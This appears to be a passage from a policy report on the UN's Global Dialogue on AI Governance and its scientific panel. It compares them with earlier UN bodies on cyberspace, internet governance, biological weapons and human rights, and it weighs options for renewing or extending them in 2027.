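Russia and Western governments disagreed for two decades over how the UN should deal with states' conduct in cyberspace. The Assembly decided in 2003 to create the first small group of government experts on the subject, and it had created four more by 2015. In December 2018 it created two rival bodies: a sixth expert group, by 138 votes to 12, and a working group open to all states, by 119 to 46. Small delegations then had to follow both. Mráz and Filipová (2026), in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, trace how this experience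 led to a single permanent body.

The Assembly set up a second open working group on 31 December 2020, according to IISD. France and its partners wanted the talks to lead to a permanent programme to carry out existing commitments. Russia and others preferred to keep the working-group format and leave room for new legal obligations. In 2022 the Assembly adopted a resolution from each camp, which meant governments could face two parallel processes again, and many of them pressed for a compromise. The chair avoided both camps' labels and settled the easier questions first, and on 11 July 2025 the working group agreed by consensus on a permanent "Global Mechanism". The Stimson Center says this ended an era of temporary UN bodies on the subject.

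The Global Mechanism is a standing institution in most respects. It has a secretariat in the UN's disarmament office, a plenary every year, two working groups and a conference due in 2030 to review how the mechanism works, though not how its members behave. The mechanism's first chair is Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also co-chaired the first Dialogue on AI. But Mráz and Filipová report that states reached no consensus on the more ambitious proposals: a detailed review of how states carry out the agreed norms, a mechanism to establish who was behind an attack, and a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

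Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) calls the agreement a major achievement but raises serious concerns about the concessions made to reach consensus. The mechanism kept a few practical activities, including exercises that use a worldwide directory of contact points. Governments can use the directory to find whom to call after an attack, but the contacts aren't obliged to respond.

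In this case, governments had voluntary norms for state conduct and had met for more than twenty years, but they still would not accept a review. This counts against the idea that states will accept review once they have agreed on norms and met often enough.

### The Internet Governance Forum

Of these bodies, the Internet Governance Forum is the most like the Dialogue. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups attend its yearly meetings, and it doesn't negotiate rules. Its founding text, the Tunis Agenda of 2005, gave it "no oversight function" and made it non-binding, as quoted by CircleID. According to the Forum, its mandate was extended in 2010 for another five years. The Assembly extended it again in 2015 for ten years.

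On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent. In its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, it promised a stable secretariat with "appropriate staffing and resources" and asked the forum to report on its results to other UN bodies. It also welcomed the more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have grown up around the yearly meeting. But the forum still can't decide anything, and nobody has to report to it. The Assembly also left funding unsettled and asked the Secretary-General for a proposal. heise online's *Internet Governance* reported that the UN's own contribution was still unclear, while Germany was offering one million euros.

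The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group that had wanted the forum to become independent of the UN, still describes it as having "no policy-making power". Some developing countries had asked for a separate forum for governments only, but they got a dialogue among governments inside the existing forum, with everyone else taking part. This may bring more ministers to the meetings, but it gives them no new way to question each other.

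Permanence was easy to accept partly because it threatened nobody. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that the United States objected to the document's language on gender, climate and development goals but let the text pass by consensus. A permanent Dialogue on AI with no new powers might also pass by consensus. Supporters could reasonably welcome that, but they could infer little from it about the prospects for a review function.

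### Weapons talks that needed everyone's agreement

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1992 and 1993, experts studied possible ways to verify compliance, and in 1995 governments began negotiating an additional agreement, or protocol. By July 2001 the chair had given them a full text. Over two days, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported the text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

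On 25 July the United States rejected the draft, saying it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other states had known Washington was critical, but few had expected it to reject the whole form of negotiation as well as the text. Some other states were holding out for demands of their own, so the United States may not have been the only obstacle, but its opposition ended the talks.

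That autumn, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The attacks did not revive the protocol. At a conference a few weeks later, the United States asked to end the negotiating group's mandate and proposed yearly meetings instead. According to the Arms Control Association, no other country wanted to end the mandate.

The next review conference, in 2006, agreed a programme of meetings and created a small support unit. *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) described its aims as "deliberately modest". The convention now has 189 members, according to NTI, and they can declare vaccine factories, past weapons programmes and the like to one another. A working group on strengthening the convention was still meeting in 2024. The American objection about business secrets applies at least as well to AI, because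 private companies hold the models and would resist showing them to foreign inspectors.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, have also been slow. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible set of rules by 2028. Moving from discussion to drafting is progress, but the text leaves open whether the rules will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The talks take place under a convention with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision.

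### What made the difference

| Body or talks | Great-power consent | Treaty or standard to apply | Technical work in advance | Outside shock | Secretariat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Human Rights | Not required for a majority vote | UN Charter and human rights declaration | Little | Decolonisation | Handled thousands of complaints | Complaint procedures, then a successor that reviews every state |
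| Seismic experts | Enough to conclude a treaty in 1996 | Test-ban treaty, negotiated in the 1990s | Twenty years, with three global trials | End of the Cold War | Small; national institutes did much of the work | Monitoring system under a new organisation |
| Cyber talks | Yes to permanence, no to review | Voluntary norms | Little | None decisive | UN disarmament office | Permanence |
| Internet Governance Forum | Enough for permanence | None for reviewing conduct | Little | None decisive | Continuous, but with uncertain funding | Permanence |
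| Biological weapons talks | The United States refused | Treaty since 1972 | Expert study in 1992–93 | Anthrax attacks, after the talks had collapsed | No support unit until 2006 | Meetings and a small support unit |

The biological weapons talks had a treaty and expert preparation, but they collapsed, and a shock soon afterwards did not revive them. These conditions are therefore not enough when a government whose cooperation is essential refuses. Inspectors would have needed to visit American sites, and a majority of other governments could not have arranged that.

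The Commission on Human Rights could do more without the great powers because it decided by majority vote and got its evidence from victims and their supporters. An accused government could deny a complaint but could not stop it from arriving. Tardu cites a conservative estimate of 20,000 complaints in 1971.

AI incidents could supply evidence in a similar way. A government or company harmed by an AI system can report the harm without the developer's permission, as Hugging Face showed. This is a good reason to think that the General Assembly, which can also decide by majority, could set up a complaint procedure. Inspections of AI laboratories look much more like the biological weapons protocol.

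A body may not need a treaty to question governments. In Equatorial Guinea the investigator could draw on the UN Charter, two human rights covenants and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty. But a body does need some standard, and the UN has no agreed one for AI companies. The "common understandings" that governments are due to seek in 2027 could become a weak standard if they describe what developers and governments should do and don't just list subjects.

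The strength of the secretariat explains less. The seismologists achieved a lot even though national institutes did much of the work. The UN's disarmament office could not give the cyber talks a review function that governments didn't want. Staff matter more once a procedure exists. Tardu notes that the 1503 procedure had no machinery to work between sessions, so cases waited for the next one.

The AI bodies meet only some of these conditions. The incidents of summer 2026 provided a shock, and the Assembly's voting rule is an advantage that the cyber and weapons talks lacked. The bodies can also draw on some technical work, though the Network did it outside the UN. They lack American consent, an agreed standard of conduct, a secure secretariat and an organised majority like the one that pushed the human rights procedures through. Developing countries have the votes for an AI procedure, but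 so far they have mostly used their influence to ask for access to the technology.

### The bodies that nobody studies

Two of these five cases led to more than talk, but 40 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the AI bodies' chances. Historians write about bodies that became important or failed dramatically, and little is recorded about a committee that met for three years, issued a report and dissolved. For example, a UN working group on cooperation among governments over internet policy met from 2016 to 2018. The Internet Governance Project mentions it in passing, in two sentences, and says that no substantive action resulted.

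A fairer estimate would take every discussion body that the Assembly created in, say, the 1970s and follow each one for forty years. The share that gained a review function would almost certainly be well below two in five. The climate panel has assessed research since 1988 and is one of the most successful bodies of its kind, but it has never gained the power to examine governments' conduct.

The histories have another bias, because insiders wrote several of them. Tardu worked for the UN's human rights division, Ringdal was an officer of the seismic group, and a UN research institute published Mráz and Filipová's account. These writers know the details well and are candid about some failures, but they are likely to see more purpose in a long process than an outsider would.

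Weak forums may even be more likely to survive, because governments have less reason to close a forum that never asks them anything difficult. If so, the Internet Governance Forum has lasted partly because it is weak, and the Dialogue's survival in 2027 would not be evidence that it is growing stronger.

### Twenty years is too slow for AI

The 1503 procedure took 23 years, the seismic group worked for 20, and the cyber talks took almost 22 from the decision to create the first expert group. At a similar pace, the AI bodies would gain their first real power in the second half of the 2040s, while frontier AI can change a great deal in a single year.

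The seismologists' early work kept its value because an underground explosion in 1996 shook the ground in much the same way as one in 1976. But tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so the Network would have to keep renewing its methods while it waited for governments to want them.

The dates also allow a more hopeful reading. Much of the time was spent waiting for the politics to change, and governments moved faster once it had. The 1503 procedure came only five years after the debates of 1965. The cyber talks went from two competing resolutions to one permanent mechanism in less than three years. The AI bodies have also been quick so far. The Panel published findings on a named company within seven months of its first meeting. If a worse accident made governments willing to act, an already drafted procedure could save years, much as the seismologists' trials did for the test-ban negotiators.

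But a procedure that governments adopt quickly can work slowly. The 1503 procedure had no time limits, and more than four years passed between the first complaint about Equatorial Guinea and the decision to make the case public. At that pace, a complaint lodged on the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in would become public in November 2030. An AI procedure would need deadlines of days or weeks for a first reply, which none of these bodies has had to meet.

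## What the first Dialogue produced and what governments could decide in 2027

The Dialogue is the only one of the three bodies whose chairs must seek an agreement among governments, and they have until the review of the Global Digital Compact to find one. Governments have so far only exchanged views there, and opinions differ on whether the Dialogue can produce a text they will accept. The first meeting provides the best evidence on that question.

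### Two days in Geneva

The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent about six months consulting governments and others, online and in person. They also invited written submissions. Civil society groups sent the largest share, according to Aneja and Gupta.

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The headcount is uncertain, since Tammsaar spoke of 2,200 participants the day after the meeting and EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200.

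The discussions followed four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes what speakers said on each. Lacina Koné, who heads an alliance for digital development in Africa, argued that people want better jobs, health and education rather than better AI. Panellists discussing human rights wanted to turn principles into concrete obligations and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit.

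The discussion of AI divides was the most relevant to a future review. Developing countries need help evaluating AI systems, setting standards for buying them and reporting incidents. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides. A government that cannot evaluate a model may never ask questions about it, and will struggle to judge the answers if it does.

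On the second afternoon, the meeting heard in a progress report that a group of UN agencies had counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, and that only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The General Assembly had asked the agencies to map this work, look for gaps and report back to the Dialogue.

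That request came in the Assembly's December 2025 document on the information society, less than four months after Resolution 79/325. So the Assembly has already arranged for the Dialogue to receive reports on one narrow subject, without amending the founding resolution. It could invite reports from governments in the same way.

### What the Co-Chairs thought governments agreed on

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. As set out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, they observed four areas of "emerging convergence":

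- AI can do a lot for development and people's lives, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone involved should consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
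- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on this together.

Almost any government could accept these four areas of convergence. None commits a particular state or company to anything or sets a date for reporting back. AI safety does not appear by name in any of them, although it had its own theme and most groups outside government had ranked it first. In Geneva, António Guterres had set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Only capacity is clearly among the areas of convergence.

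The Co-Chairs also acknowledged disagreement about the "institutional forms" of AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation quotes them. That disagreement is a problem for a review function because it covers who would ask the questions and where. EJIL: Talk! found a similar gap in the national statements, in which many governments called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. This may be partly because the Dialogue is limited to non-military AI.

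Governments may be able to agree on more than the summary contains. Nobody negotiated it, and the two ambassadors describing the views of 163 delegations had good reason to avoid anything a delegation might dispute. But it gives the 2027 talks little to build on.

Child protection looks like the best candidate for something more specific. Joris de Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation, singles it out from the recurring themes. Tabassi and colleagues report that G7 leaders had agreed in June on age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Governments that avoid the language of human rights may still accept a text on child protection. They could also report on it easily, since a country can say whether it has outlawed such images without letting anyone inspect a laboratory.

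### Civil society's complaints about access

The Co-Chairs met critics the next day, at an event organised by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on human rights and technology, and an Indian research centre. According to GNI's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, several civil society organisations said they had not had a chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also wanted to know how the organisers chose contributors and what they did with the input. Participants who discussed human rights had found the two days weaker on the subject than they had hoped.

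Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and pointed to efforts to pay for people who could not afford the journey. López said that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

Organisers vetted the delegates in advance, and Richardson calls the Dialogue a closed meeting. Civil society did have a prominent speaker in the closing plenary, where Chima (2026) spoke for the Association for Progressive Communications (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). Aneja and Gupta list the absence of the United States among the event's failings. That is slightly harsh, because a White House adviser spoke there, though not at a senior level.

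Five civil society coalitions later issued a joint assessment, which CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises. They asked for help with visas for participants from developing countries, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, and another way to contribute for people who do not get to speak. They also asked the Co-Chairs to put red lines in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative AI design and AI that uses lethal force. The military part of that last ban would fall outside the Dialogue's mandate. None of the bans is among the four areas of convergence.

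These groups want more influence, and no two-day meeting could satisfy them all. Three-minute speeches from each of the 1,000 organisations in Geneva would have taken 50 hours. But their access matters for any future review, because governments rarely volunteer evidence against themselves.

A good written procedure would probably help more than extra speaking slots. The next Co-Chairs could publish what they did with the main proposals they received and why they left others out. Aneja and Gupta go further and want formal routes for evidence from affected communities, as well as regular regional meetings with their own resources. Such meetings would also partly address the complaint of Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, that even well-meant discussions of AI governance happen too often in Geneva.

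### The calendar for 2027

According to the UN, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the next Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026. South Korea belongs to the Network and took part in its third joint test, so Cha can call on officials who know how to evaluate models. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and no frontier AI company, so under any procedure for raising concerns, it would nearly always be the country raising them.

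The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. That is little more than six months after the Co-Chairs' appointment. De Mooij argues that the period between the meetings will determine whether wide participation leads to a common political understanding. This seems right, because two days of speeches leave hardly any time to negotiate.

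The Panel's first full annual report is due in time for the New York meeting. In 2026 governments had only five days between the preliminary report and the Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, ask for a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the governments' talks before May. Williams and Cha could create a simple version by inviting the Panel's Co-Chairs to the consultations. Publishing the report in March would also help.

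The talks on "common understandings" could continue through the summer, because the text is meant for the review. The UN General Assembly specified only that the review take place during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. De Mooij gives September 2027, while Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028, and either could be right. A later review would give the talks more time and would not immediately endanger the Panel, whose members serve until February 2029.

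By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General, since Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House points out that his successor could give the Dialogue less priority but cannot abolish it, because the Assembly created it. The Secretary-General supplies the secretariat, proposes the UN budget and draws up the list of candidates for the Panel. Guterres also used the office to call for common baselines and verification, which his successor may not do. The Security Council recommends every Secretary-General and any permanent member can veto a candidate, so nobody gets the job over strong American or Chinese objections. The successor's first budget proposal, for 2028, will be a better guide to the UN's AI work than speeches.

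### Renewal without changes

The Assembly could renew both bodies with one sentence continuing the terms of reference in Resolution 79/325. It would be sensible to add a second sentence asking the Secretary-General for 40 candidates to serve from February 2029, because the present text does not make fully clear whether the first request covers later panels.

A majority of the states voting could pass this. The 117 votes for the Panel's members in February 2026 suggest that such a majority exists, although voting for 40 named experts is not quite the same as voting to keep both bodies indefinitely. The United States could vote against the text and lose again, or it might let the text pass because it would create no new powers.

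One sign of this outcome would be a draft of the common understandings that lists subjects such as capacity, children and compatible rules in much the same words as the Geneva summary. Another would be donors renewing their gifts while no government asks for permanent posts. The third Dialogue would then meet in 2028 with the same functions as the first.

### Modest additions

Governments could also keep both bodies and add one or more small procedures. The three below are all voluntary, so a resolution would be enough to establish them.

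| Addition | What the Assembly could write | Function it would add |
|---|---|---|
| National reports | "Invites" states to report to the Dialogue every two years on how they are carrying out the common understandings | Receiving reports |
| Contact point for incidents | "Invites" each state to name an office to receive other states' questions about AI incidents and answer them | Consulting on a concern |
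| Formal reply to the Panel | "Invites" states and companies to respond within 60 days to findings about them, and has the secretariat publish the responses | A limited form of consulting on a concern |

National reports would be the easiest option for governments to accept. Governments already present voluntary reviews of their progress on the Sustainable Development Goals at a UN forum each July, and Resolution 79/325 ties the Dialogue to the same goals. Governments would describe their own records favorably. The reports would be more useful if other delegations could ask about them and if the common understandings included something specific to report on; otherwise, governments will send lists of projects.

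A contact point could start with very little money. The UN agencies' online hub already lists contacts for countries that want AI training, and the secretariat could add an incident office for each state. Getting an answer is harder, so the new text would need to say that offices are expected to reply, which the directory for cyberattacks does not. The United States and China would also need to name offices, or other countries would have nobody to contact about most frontier models. Both could name the offices that handle their bilateral channel, agreed in September.

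The Panel makes no recommendations, so a formal reply would address its findings. A government could say whether it accepts a finding and what it has done about the problem. British ministers normally answer a parliamentary committee's report within about two months, and they don't have to agree with it. OpenAI could have used a similar procedure to correct or dispute the September brief. India and Russia might object that replies would draw the Panel into policy.

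A majority could adopt any of these, but the UN Charter requires two-thirds of those voting for budget questions, so an addition that needs new staff would face a higher threshold. Broad agreement also matters more than it does for a simple renewal, because a government that voted against a contact point is unlikely to staff one. The participants whose views Tabassi and colleagues summarise agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They doubted that the September 2026 Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

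Supporters could improve their chances by combining incident reporting with help for the countries that need it, by training their officials to record and investigate AI incidents. This would be a much smaller project than the six-part roadmap in the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), so it would probably be easier to finish in time.

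The first encouraging sign would be a written draft from Williams and Cha before May that names priorities and asks governments to act. A session on incidents in the New York programme would also be encouraging, as would a few governments reporting on themselves without waiting for the Assembly. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest that a small group of countries pilot joint trials of AI under their different rules and share the results openly. The same group could exchange incident contacts and show other countries how the arrangement works.

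### Lapse or merger

The Assembly would have to adopt a text to discontinue the two bodies, and there is little sign of a majority for that. They could also fade through neglect, without any agreement to end them.

Participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarise said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. That is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which has it meet "annually". But if the officials who plan UN meetings share this belief, the Dialogue could end after New York without any vote to end it. The Assembly could prevent this by naming a venue and a host event for 2028.

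A more speculative option is for the Assembly to save money by merging the Dialogue into the Internet Governance Forum or the yearly forum on the information society. The resolution would have to transfer the Dialogue's topics and give the Panel a new place to present its report. Developing countries that fought for a separate process on AI would have to accept losing it, and the other forum's supporters, who may not want AI to take over their programme, would have to accept the merger. Chatham House proposes only that the Dialogue share a venue with the ITU's AI summit and the information society forum, as it did in 2026, with safeguards against corporate influence. This would save money without changing any of their mandates.

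If the new Secretary-General's savings plans grouped the UN's digital forums together as duplicates, that would be an early sign of a merger. The Dialogue would appear to be lapsing if nobody had scheduled a 2028 meeting by the end of the review.

The Panel has a later deadline. Its current members' terms end in February 2029, and the first selection took less than six months. If the Secretary-General has not opened a new call for candidates by about August 2028, the Panel may well have no members when those terms end.
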